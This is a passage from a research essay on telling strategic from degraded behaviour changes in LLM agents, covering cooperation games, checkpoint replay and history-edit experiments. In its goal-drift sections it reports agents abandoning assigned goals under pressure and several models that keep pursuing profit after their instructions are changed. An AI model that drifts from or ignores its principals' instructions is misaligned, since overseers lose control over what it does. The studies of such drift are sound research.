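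The table gives cooperation rates in percent for five of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Visible rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
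| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues report a decline in cooperation in 18 combinations of model and game, but the size of the decline varies greatly. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, cooperation fell by 85 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, but by only three for Mistral-7B. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher at every length from two rounds up. GPT-OSS-120B belongs to both groups, depending on the game, so the decline isn't a fixed property of the model.

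In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 84.9% with three visible rounds to 36.2% with five. Five rounds of moves take up only a few lines, so the agent was probably not struggling with too much text, which is one kind of degradation. Liu and colleagues also kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game and replaced most of it with invented cooperation, which restored much of the lost cooperation in most models. The content of the history seems to have mattered more than its length.

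These experiments varied the history from the start of each run, and none reset an agent after its behavior had changed. They show that visible history affects the cooperation rate, but not that a particular agent would have stopped defecting if the experimenter had shortened its history. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### How many rounds did they play?

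The paper says that each game lasted 500 rounds, but also that each game continued with a probability of 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. If the games had ended at random in this way, fewer than 1% would have reached round 500.

The agents apparently played all 500 rounds. Seven models, four games, nine lengths and three seeds make 756 runs, and 756 runs of 500 rounds would give 378,000 reasoning traces, which is the number the paper reports. The paper also quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500. The 99% chance probably appeared only in the prompt.

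Game length affects how to read the results for long histories, because an agent can't see 80 past rounds until it has played 80. With random endings, more than half of the games would have stopped before then, so the 80-round condition would often have tested a much shorter history. With 500 rounds, the agents had a full 80-round history for most of the game.

### A reset removes the evidence too

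The most serious objection to these tests is that text that might confuse an agent is often text a good strategist would use. *When to Forget* (2026) makes this point about agents that use tools, where a record of an old failure may be clutter or may describe a constraint that still applies. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) notes that discarding history can help when stale material blocks a new solution, but always loses evidence.

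In a social dilemma, a longer memory can reduce an agent's cooperation without any degradation. Suppose an agent defects if its memory contains any defection by its partner and cooperates otherwise. The partner tries to cooperate every time but defects by accident in 1% of rounds. With a memory of *h* rounds, the agent cooperates whenever none of the last *h* rounds contains an accident, which has a probability of 0.99^*h*. That probability is about 98% for a memory of two rounds and about 45% for a memory of 80.

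This agent is unforgiving, and a more patient one would earn more. But it has lost no facts, holds no false beliefs, and follows the same rule whether it remembers 80 rounds or two. A researcher who shortened its memory to two rounds would see cooperation return and might wrongly conclude that the long history had confused it.

Defection that continues after a reset can also be mistaken for strategy. When Liu and colleagues showed their agents no history, cooperation was below 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations, so most of these models would probably defect right after a mid-game reset, whatever had happened before it. If the agent in the 500-round example kept defecting after a full reset, that would not show that its earlier defection was deliberate, because the model might simply play that way without a history.

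That default also depends on how the model answers. When Liu and colleagues asked for a move in the prisoner's dilemma without any reasoning, every model cooperated at least 87% of the time with no history. The experimenter therefore needs to measure what the model does with no history, using the same prompt, before drawing conclusions from a reset.

### Short and long memories in the same game

The main experiment lengthened the history for every player at once, so an agent that saw 80 rounds faced partners that also saw 80 rounds and often defected more. The agent's defection could have been a response to theirs.

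Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two by pairing an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. Across five models in the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less in every pairing, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the short-memory agent cooperated in 32.3% of moves and the long-memory agent in 4.2%.

The long-memory agent may have had good reason to defect. As the paper describes the trust game, when the first player cooperates, the second earns 10 points for cooperating and 6 for defecting. When the first player defects, the second earns nothing for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a partner that cooperates 32.3% of the time, the second player averages about 4.6 points a round by defecting and 3.2 by cooperating, ignoring any effect on later rounds.

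The two roles also have different payoffs, and the short-memory agent always has the first role in the reported results. Some of the gap could come from the role rather than the memory. Swapping the roles would have tested this.

The public goods game has the same payoffs for everyone. Here Liu and colleagues mixed agents with two and 80 visible rounds in groups of three:

| Cooperation rate | Three short | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long |
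|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that even one long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit this conclusion, but those for Llama-4-Scout-17B don't, because its mixed groups cooperated more than its groups of only short-memory agents. The low cooperation figure for Llama's groups of only long-memory agents is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

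When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory ones, it cooperated in 37.7% of its moves and they cooperated in 5.0% of theirs. All three had the same model, game and payoffs, so the gap probably came from how much history they could see. But the long-memory agents could have been repeating old patterns or reasoning from a fuller record, and this comparison doesn't show which.

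### Agents that take over a run

Two studies of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, gave agents histories they had not produced. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a stock portfolio with a goal such as cutting emissions, then used news and emails to push them toward a competing goal, such as profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each agent's investments with those it made without that pressure, and repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

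With a plainly worded goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximize profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when told to cut emissions. More forceful instructions substantially reduced the drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell those it already held.

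Arike and colleagues then changed the profit-seeking phase to find out what was causing the drift:

- They replaced the phase with a message that repeated a single token until it was just as long. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences and left the incoming messages alone. Agents drifted more as these examples accumulated, which suggests that they were copying the pattern. Most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant, though, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.
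- They had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's histories, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than on its own histories. Claude bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done on its own. Most individual differences were again not significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

The swap suggests that both the history and the model matter. It also gives a reason to doubt that the drift was strategic, because the instructions were to return to the original goal and Claude usually managed to.

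Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal of maximizing profit, with only minor fluctuations. They then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten more steps, using ten seeds per model.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Their recovery shows that an agent could still follow the instructions in that situation, so the others' drift was probably not a sound response to the market. However, every model took over from the same run, so a different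 history might have produced a different ranking.

Some of what looked like drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the prompt didn't specify that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held, but it consistently recovered fully when the prompt did. An agent that leaves old holdings alone may have read an ambiguous instruction differently from the experimenter.

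Menon and colleagues also tested models with histories the models had produced themselves. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude mostly switched. The researchers leave open whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the new instruction or chose to stick with the old goal.

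The effect of an inherited history depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pressured them to prioritize by medical need instead. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably.

### Memory that survives the reset

A behavior can continue after a reset if its cause was outside the deleted text. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island but kept the agents' notes.

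Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four building and throwing tasks, and compared them with 13 fresh agents with blank memory files. The experienced agents generally did better. Eight of them built more than two five-block towers within an hour, while only two of the fresh agents did. But on the task of building the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent.

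Agent 7, a weak builder, had written in its notes that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false, but the error survived 30 resets of the conversation and the island because the agent could reread it in its notes every hour. When the researchers erased every mention of the belief and ran the agent again, its tallest-tower score rose significantly. Someone who saw only the resets might have mistaken the throwing for a settled preference.

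Restoring an agent's instructions may not be enough either. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent a file describing it as careful and open about uncertainty, and then edited the file to make it quick and decisive. The agent built up memories under the new description before Tallam restored the old one. A second model scored its answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

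| Self-description | Memories from the edited period | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Original, restored after the edit | Yes | 5.4 |

The restored agent kept (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68 of the shift. Tallam presents this as drift carried by memory, but it could also be a reasonable response to what the agent remembered, since users had repeatedly told it during the edited period that they valued speed and confidence. The experiment didn't test whether an agent with the original description would also have become more decisive after hearing this. The test was also very small, with one agent model and five tasks.

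### When the world has changed

A behavior can also persist after a reset because of what remains in the environment. In Menon and colleagues' test with a change of goal, the agents took over a portfolio, and many put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Their drift scores stayed above zero partly because of another agent's purchases.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, reverses the usual reset by clearing the saved variables and results while keeping the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the agent had been getting less than 70% of the later questions right, and fell substantially on tasks where it had been doing better. *LongDS-Bench* suggests that clearing the saved work removes errors from struggling runs and useful results from successful ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if the reset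 did nothing, because unusually low or high scores tend to move closer to the average on a second attempt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner is part of the agent's environment. By round 310, the agent has defected ten times, and a partner that retaliates will be defecting too. An agent with no memory of these rounds may cooperate once, see the partner defect, and start defecting itself. The experimenter could then mistake this new response for a continuation of the earlier defection. To test fairly whether cooperation returns, the experimenter also has to restore the partner to its state before the agent began to defect.

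## What happens when the run is replayed from just before the change?

An experimenter who has saved a checkpoint, the whole state of a run, can restore the partner, the environment and the agent's history to where they were before the agent began to defect, and let the run go on from there. Each run that starts from the checkpoint is a continuation, and the experimenter can run as many as the budget allows. As with identical copies of the agent, the experimenter can estimate how likely the change was from how often it happens across the continuations.

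For the agent that cooperated for 300 rounds and then defected for 200, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the checkpoint. One just before the agent's move in round 301 shows whether the switch was already likely by then. A second one, before round 300, shows whether the events of that round mattered.
2. Save the environment, the software state and the history. The environment includes the scores and the partner. The software state includes the agent's memory stores, anything the program holds only in working memory, and the position of its random-number generators.
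3. Restore all of this, and check that the result matches what was saved.
4. Run many continuations with the same model and the same sampling settings.
5. Compare the continuations with the original run, and with continuations from the other checkpoint.

Some experimenters rerun the recorded actions from the start instead of saving the state. This rebuilds the state if the environment is deterministic, meaning the same actions always have the same results.

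### Three kinds of agreement

"The replay worked" can mean several things. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish three properties, which support different claims:

| Property | Meaning | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Restored state | The continuation starts from the same environment and software state as the original | Any claim about this run |
| Exact replay | With the same random draws and a fixed rule for choosing actions, every later step is identical | "In this run, the agent would have cooperated in round 301 if its partner had cooperated in round 300" |
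| Agreement in distribution | With fresh random draws, each outcome is as likely as it would have been from the original state | "The partner's defection raised the chance of a switch from 15% to 85%" |

A replay usually only needs to match the original run in distribution to diagnose a change of behavior, but this is harder to check than an exact match. The live run gives only one continuation, which isn't enough to estimate how likely each outcome was. The experimenter needs repeated continuations from an independent reference, such as a state rebuilt from the recorded actions, and should decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate.

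### Identical copies that were all wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the mismatch between restored copies and the live run in AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent's tool calls can fail at random. They replaced the language model with a script containing the right answers, which retried failed calls up to ten times. They took snapshots at 24 points partway through tasks, restored each one five times, and compared the copies with the live run.

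| States in which there was a difference | Tool-failure rate 0.05 | Tool-failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five restored copies | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Between restored copy and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Between restored copy and live run, with the random stream's position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| In the final score, under any condition | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they did not record the random-number generator's position in its sequence. A generator produces a long fixed sequence from a starting number called a seed. The live run had already used part of its sequence, but each restored copy started again from the beginning. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, and the live run had different ones. The copies agreed with the live run about as often as unrelated draws would have. Pakhomov and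 Nijkamp estimate that unrelated draws would differ in 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher.

The final scores never differed because the script retried its calls until they succeeded. A researcher who compared only scores would have concluded that the replay was perfect. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how much differences during a replay would change an agent's behavior. They could easily matter, because an agent reads its error messages and may change its plans after one.

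The same fault would distort a replay of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a random-number generator makes the partner defect by accident in 1% of rounds. If 40 continuations all restart the generator from the same seed, the accidents fall in the same rounds in all 40. The continuations will then look too much alike, and the experimenter may attribute to the agent a consistency that came from the software. The experimenter needs the generator's saved position to replay the run exactly, but needs fresh draws for every continuation to estimate how likely a switch was.

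A restore can also fail without raising an error. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using an older copy in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Models that run on someone else's servers

Many agents use a hosted model, which a company runs on its own machines. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to one such model, with identical text and the same seed. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled gave the same answer in all 34 calls. The sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

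Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of hosted models varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from sampling. This happens because computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, and the rounding depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed, replayed exactly.

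With a hosted model, an experimenter can usually restore the state but can't replay the agent's later moves exactly. The experimenter can therefore estimate how likely an outcome was, but mostly can't establish what would have happened in this particular run.

### When a replay passes one check and fails another

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent. They reran the agent's code without the model, so an ideal replay would have reproduced everything. They replayed each run twice with the benchmark's declared settings and twice with those settings plus a reset of the random-number generator before every step, for 284 attempts in total.

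| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap between the methods shrinks from 26 runs to four, then to zero, as the check becomes weaker. Most of the 26 had different login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in, because the tokens' expiry times are partly random. The remaining four had real differences in the phone app's database that didn't affect the verdict.

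The differences in text seldom affected the databases in Liu and Lu's replays, which ran fixed code that can't react to what it reads. A language model might react to those differences, so a replay meant for studying an agent's behavior has to meet the strictest of these checks, or the experimenter has to show that they don't matter.

Even the strictest check can miss a difference in the replayed state. One run that had logged in 20 times passed both when replayed with the declared settings and when replayed with the generator reset before every step. The declared settings produced 20 different tokens, while the resets produced the same one each time. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to edit a playlist with the first. The edit succeeded with the declared settings but failed with the resets, because logging out had cancelled the only token.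 An agent continuing from the reset version would suddenly get errors unrelated to its goals or its memory. Liu and Lu chose this case, in an old version of AppWorld, to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Which step committed the run?

Once the replay is reliable, an experimenter can use it to look for the moment when the change became likely. Shah's software, also called Causal Agent Replay, does this for failed runs. For each step *k*, it keeps everything before that step, has the same model choose again, and runs forward, repeating this *K* times. It then compares how often the new runs end badly with the original outcome, and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

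Choosing again at one step also redraws every step after it. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides whether to grant a refund, and then issues it. It decides wrongly 30% of the time, and it did so in this run. If the software redraws the greeting, it also redraws the decision, so only 30% of continuations end badly. Redrawing the decision also gives 30%. Redrawing the last step gives 100%, because the agent has already decided. The greeting therefore appears to matter as much as the decision.

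Shah solves this by picking the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision. The result depends partly on the number of continuations. With too few, the estimate of a real effect at a late step may be too uncertain to count, and the rule will then give an earlier step.

The rule also works poorly when a failure needs two mistakes. Avoiding either one would have saved the run, so each looks fully responsible. Shah instead divides the blame using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that the software could hold fixed. In a simulated run with two necessary mistakes and one irrelevant step, the method gave the mistakes blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91.

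Shah tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial models in which he had planted the causes. The software is designed to report how often replayed actions match the originals, but the paper gives no figure for this, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a point of commitment may come before the change point that CUSUM finds. If new draws from round 300 usually lead to cooperation, but new draws from round 301 nearly always lead to defection, then the events of round 300 committed the run to defection before the agent first defected, which narrows the search to a few events.

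### Replaying the agent's own move as a placebo

Some failed runs will succeed on replay even if the experimenter corrects nothing, because the agent's outputs are sampled again. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents pay refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A second model examines a failed run and proposes a different action for one step. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

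The software then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score is the success rate after the new action minus the success rate after the placebo.

Canale and Soulis also replayed the agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Random steps scored −0.6 points against the placebo, close to the expected zero. The best of the 13 models they tested scored 51.3 points.

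Recovery was this common even though Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that seemed stable. They replayed each failed run from its first irreversible action and discarded it if more than 20% of the continuations succeeded. For the 62 failures they kept, an average of 3.5% of these continuations succeeded. The jump to 27.7% suggests that an agent's chance of recovery depends heavily on where the replay starts, although some of the jump could come from selecting runs with low rates.

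In one run, the agent had paid the right refunds but sent a faulty email at step 43. Seven models proposed a better email, and all five continuations from each proposal succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo at that step. This correction probably made things worse, which would not have been clear from its success rate alone. With only five continuations, the standard error of a rate of three in five is about 22 percentage points, so the placebo rates at steps 42 and 43 may not really differ.

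Canale and Soulis's environment has no random events, and before their software changes anything, it checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. This avoids the problem with random streams, but few social simulations are this simple.

They also warn that a repair can work without addressing the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may save the run.

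The same design would work in the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter forces the agent to cooperate in round 301 in half of the continuations, and to defect, as it originally did, in the other half. From round 302 the agent chooses for itself. If it keeps cooperating after the forced cooperation but not after the forced defection, the first defection caused the later ones, perhaps because the partner retaliated or because the agent copied its own last move. If it defects from round 302 in both halves, the first defection was more likely a symptom than the cause.

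### Forty continuations from each of two checkpoints

Suppose the partner defected in round 300, and the software then condensed the history into a summary. The experimenter runs 40 continuations from before round 300 and 40 from just before the agent's move in round 301. A continuation counts as a switch if the agent defects in at least 15 of the 20 rounds from 301 to 320. If a share *p* of *n* continuations are switches, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

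| Checkpoint | Continuations with a switch | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 300 | 6 of 40 | 15% | 5.6 points |
| Before round 301 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 5.6 points |

The difference is 70 points, with a standard error of √(5.6² + 5.6²), or about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 54 to 86 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and something that happened between the two checkpoints made the switch likely.

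The defection and the summary both happened between those two checkpoints, though. A third checkpoint, after the defection but before the summary, could help to separate their effects. The software would write a new summary in each continuation, and the experimenter could compare the continuations where the summary swapped the names of the two options to those where it didn't. If the agent switches only after a swapped summary, the change was degradation.

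Forty continuations from each checkpoint are enough here because the effect is so large. If the shares had been 50% and 60%, the standard error of the difference would have been about 11 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 200 continuations from each checkpoint.

The sample size should be the number of continuations, not the number of moves. An agent that has started to defect tends to keep defecting, so the 20 moves in one continuation may carry little more information than a single move. Treating all 800 moves in 40 continuations as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error from 5.6 points to about 1.3.

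All 80 continuations also come from a single original run. They show what made the switch likely in that run, but the agent might have switched for another reason in a different run of the same game.

### Does a wide spread mean confusion?

A mixture of outcomes across replays can seem like a sign of degradation, because a coherent agent should do the same thing each time in the same situation, while a confused one might do anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of this idea into a measurement of whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

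They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the answers differ. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities, and two alternatives gave similar results.

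Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They call this their most robust finding. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but often not on the hardest ones.

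Harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests this may reflect the questions rather than the models, because for many questions a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can.

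One of the paper's own results also counts against the idea that length itself causes inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that happens to reason for a long time may already be struggling.

### The need for a target

The formula requires a correct answer to calculate bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and chose tasks that had one. In a social dilemma, the choice of target can reverse the result. If we score each of the 40 continuations from before round 301 as 0 when the agent switched to defection and 1 when it kept cooperating, the average is 0.15 and the variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13.

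| If the correct behavior is to | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Switch to defection | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The same 40 continuations look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal in one row and like incoherent behavior in the other. With a single yes-or-no outcome, error-incoherence always equals the share of correct runs. An experimenter who doesn't know which behavior is correct can still report the variance, as Hägele and colleagues did for open-ended safety questions.

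Even with a target, a model can be consistent without being competent. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the "Hot Mess" paper, agreed and explained that the measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance. Another coauthor wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. After the criticism, they revised their blog post to clarify the narrower meaning.

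*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* criticizes the measure for also pooling errors with different causes. An agent may have lost track of something it read early on, never looked for a fact it needed, or understood the situation but judged it badly. The post predicts that losing track of information accounts for most of the inconsistency, but reports no experiment.

### Random on purpose, or perfectly stuck

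A strategic agent can have good reason to be unpredictable. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best way to play many games is a mixed strategy, in which a player picks moves at random with fixed probabilities. Much of this play would count as incoherent under the measure.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A player that forgives a defection one third of the time can break the cycle. In 40 continuations from just after a partner's defection, this player would defect in about 27 and cooperate in about 13, which is close to the widest spread possible. In 40 continuations from just after the partner cooperated, it would cooperate every time. Randomness that appears only where forgiveness is useful is some evidence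 of a strategy. An agent that can't follow its history would be more likely to vary after either move.

Degradation can also produce perfect agreement:

| | Continuations agree | Continuations vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic change** | The agent punishes any defection forever | The agent forgives at random |
| **Degradation** | The agent repeats its last move whatever happens | The agent guesses because its summary is unclear |

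By round 310, an agent that repeats its last move has defected ten times, and it will defect in all 40 continuations from there. The standard error formula then gives zero, which is misleading because a behavior with a true probability of about 7% still has a 5% chance of never appearing in 40 tries. More continuations would reduce that chance, but they wouldn't distinguish this agent from one that is punishing its partner, because both defect every time. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the history the agents see. If it showed that the partner had never defected, the punisher would have no reason to continue, but the agent that repeats its last move would still defect.

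## Does the behavior follow the evidence and the incentives?

To tell a strategist from an agent that merely repeats its last move, an experimenter can restore a checkpoint, change one thing that would matter to the strategist, and see whether the behavior changes. The experimenter can change the evidence by editing the history the agent sees, or the incentives by announcing new payoffs.

The history edit that takes the least compute tests a single decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep every earlier step of a run fixed, edit the text the model sees at one step, and sample several actions from both the original and the edited text. They don't rerun the rest of the task, because that takes a lot of compute and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. They look for information that is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. An experimenter could test for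 each fault by restoring a missing fact, correcting a degraded one, moving a buried one to the end of the context, or deleting polluting text. For the agent in the 500-round example, a hundred samples of the move in round 311 would show whether an edit changes that move, but not whether the agent would keep cooperating afterwards.

### Four kinds of history edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behavior on its history should edit that history at a restored checkpoint and let the agent continue. They name four classes of edit:

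| Edit | What the experimenter does | Example in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Corrects the errors in the record | Gives the two options their right names in a garbled summary |
| Different source | Keeps the words but changes who appears to have written them | Presents the agent's own note as a message from another agent |
| Placebo history | Replaces the record with neutral or invented text of the same length | Replaces 80 real rounds with 80 invented ones |
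| Inserted error or summary | Adds a fault or a summary where there was none | Swaps the names of the options in an accurate record |

Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested repaired histories in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running sum, then replayed the hundredth turn with different numbers of errors in the history. The models made more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes.

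Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from math and logic problems and changed only their apparent source, placing the same words either in the model's own reasoning or in messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the rate of explicit correction was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim appeared to come from outside the model's own reasoning. A model may have some reason to trust its own work more than other sources, but the claims were equally wrong in both places. An agent might therefore follow a garbled summary that it takes for its own, yet catch the same error in someone else's message.

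Guanghui Min and colleagues tested the effect of inserted summaries at 590 points in AppWorld runs where software had condensed the history. They rebuilt the state at each point, then continued the run three to five times with the new summary and three to five times with a less condensed history. The new summary raised the study's burden score by 0.131 after one action and by 0.509 after five. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the published analysis and reproduced its tables, but note that nobody has measured whether the rebuilt states matched.

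Their example of a placebo is the synthetic history that Liu and colleagues used, which raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. But a record of steady cooperation is evidence that the partner will cooperate, so it isn't inert like a medical placebo. The repeated token that Arike and colleagues used in their study of goal drift was closer to an inert filler.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also propose, but have not run, an experiment comparing eight versions of the history at the same checkpoints. Comparing a short history with a long, error-free one would measure the effect of length. Comparing a repaired history with the original would measure the effect of errors. Attributing the same errors to the agent in one version and to a predecessor in another would measure the effect of the source. They estimate that the experiment could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points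 with 288 checkpoints and three continuations of each version.

### A repaired history in a damaged world

Unlike a running sum, most agent tasks have an environment that an error can damage. If an agent has deleted a file and the experimenter edits the history to show that it didn't, the file is still missing. The agent now has a false record, so the next error message it gets will make no sense to it.

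ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software, gives an idea of how much damage can carry over. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when given a correct copy of the software before each one, and 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier fixes. The benchmark changed the environment but not the history. An experimenter who repaired only the history in such a run might see the agent keep failing because of the broken code and wrongly conclude that the history had done no harm.

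Editing an agent's history to show only cooperation can appear to fail because of the agent's partner. If the partner still remembers the agent's ten defections, as it can after a reset, it will keep retaliating. The agent will take this for an unprovoked betrayal and defect.

To measure the full effect of an error, the experimenter has to restart from before it happened or repair both the history and the environment. Repairing the history alone shows only how the agent would act in the current environment if it had seen a different history.

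### Invented cooperation in the Trust Game

In the experiment with synthetic histories, Liu and colleagues always showed the agents 80 past rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds, in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points. They did this before every move of new 500-round runs, with three runs per setting. The real rounds came from the two agents' ongoing play. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with results from the main experiment in the last row for comparison:

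| Visible history | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout-17B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 6.9 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 34.8 |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 31.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
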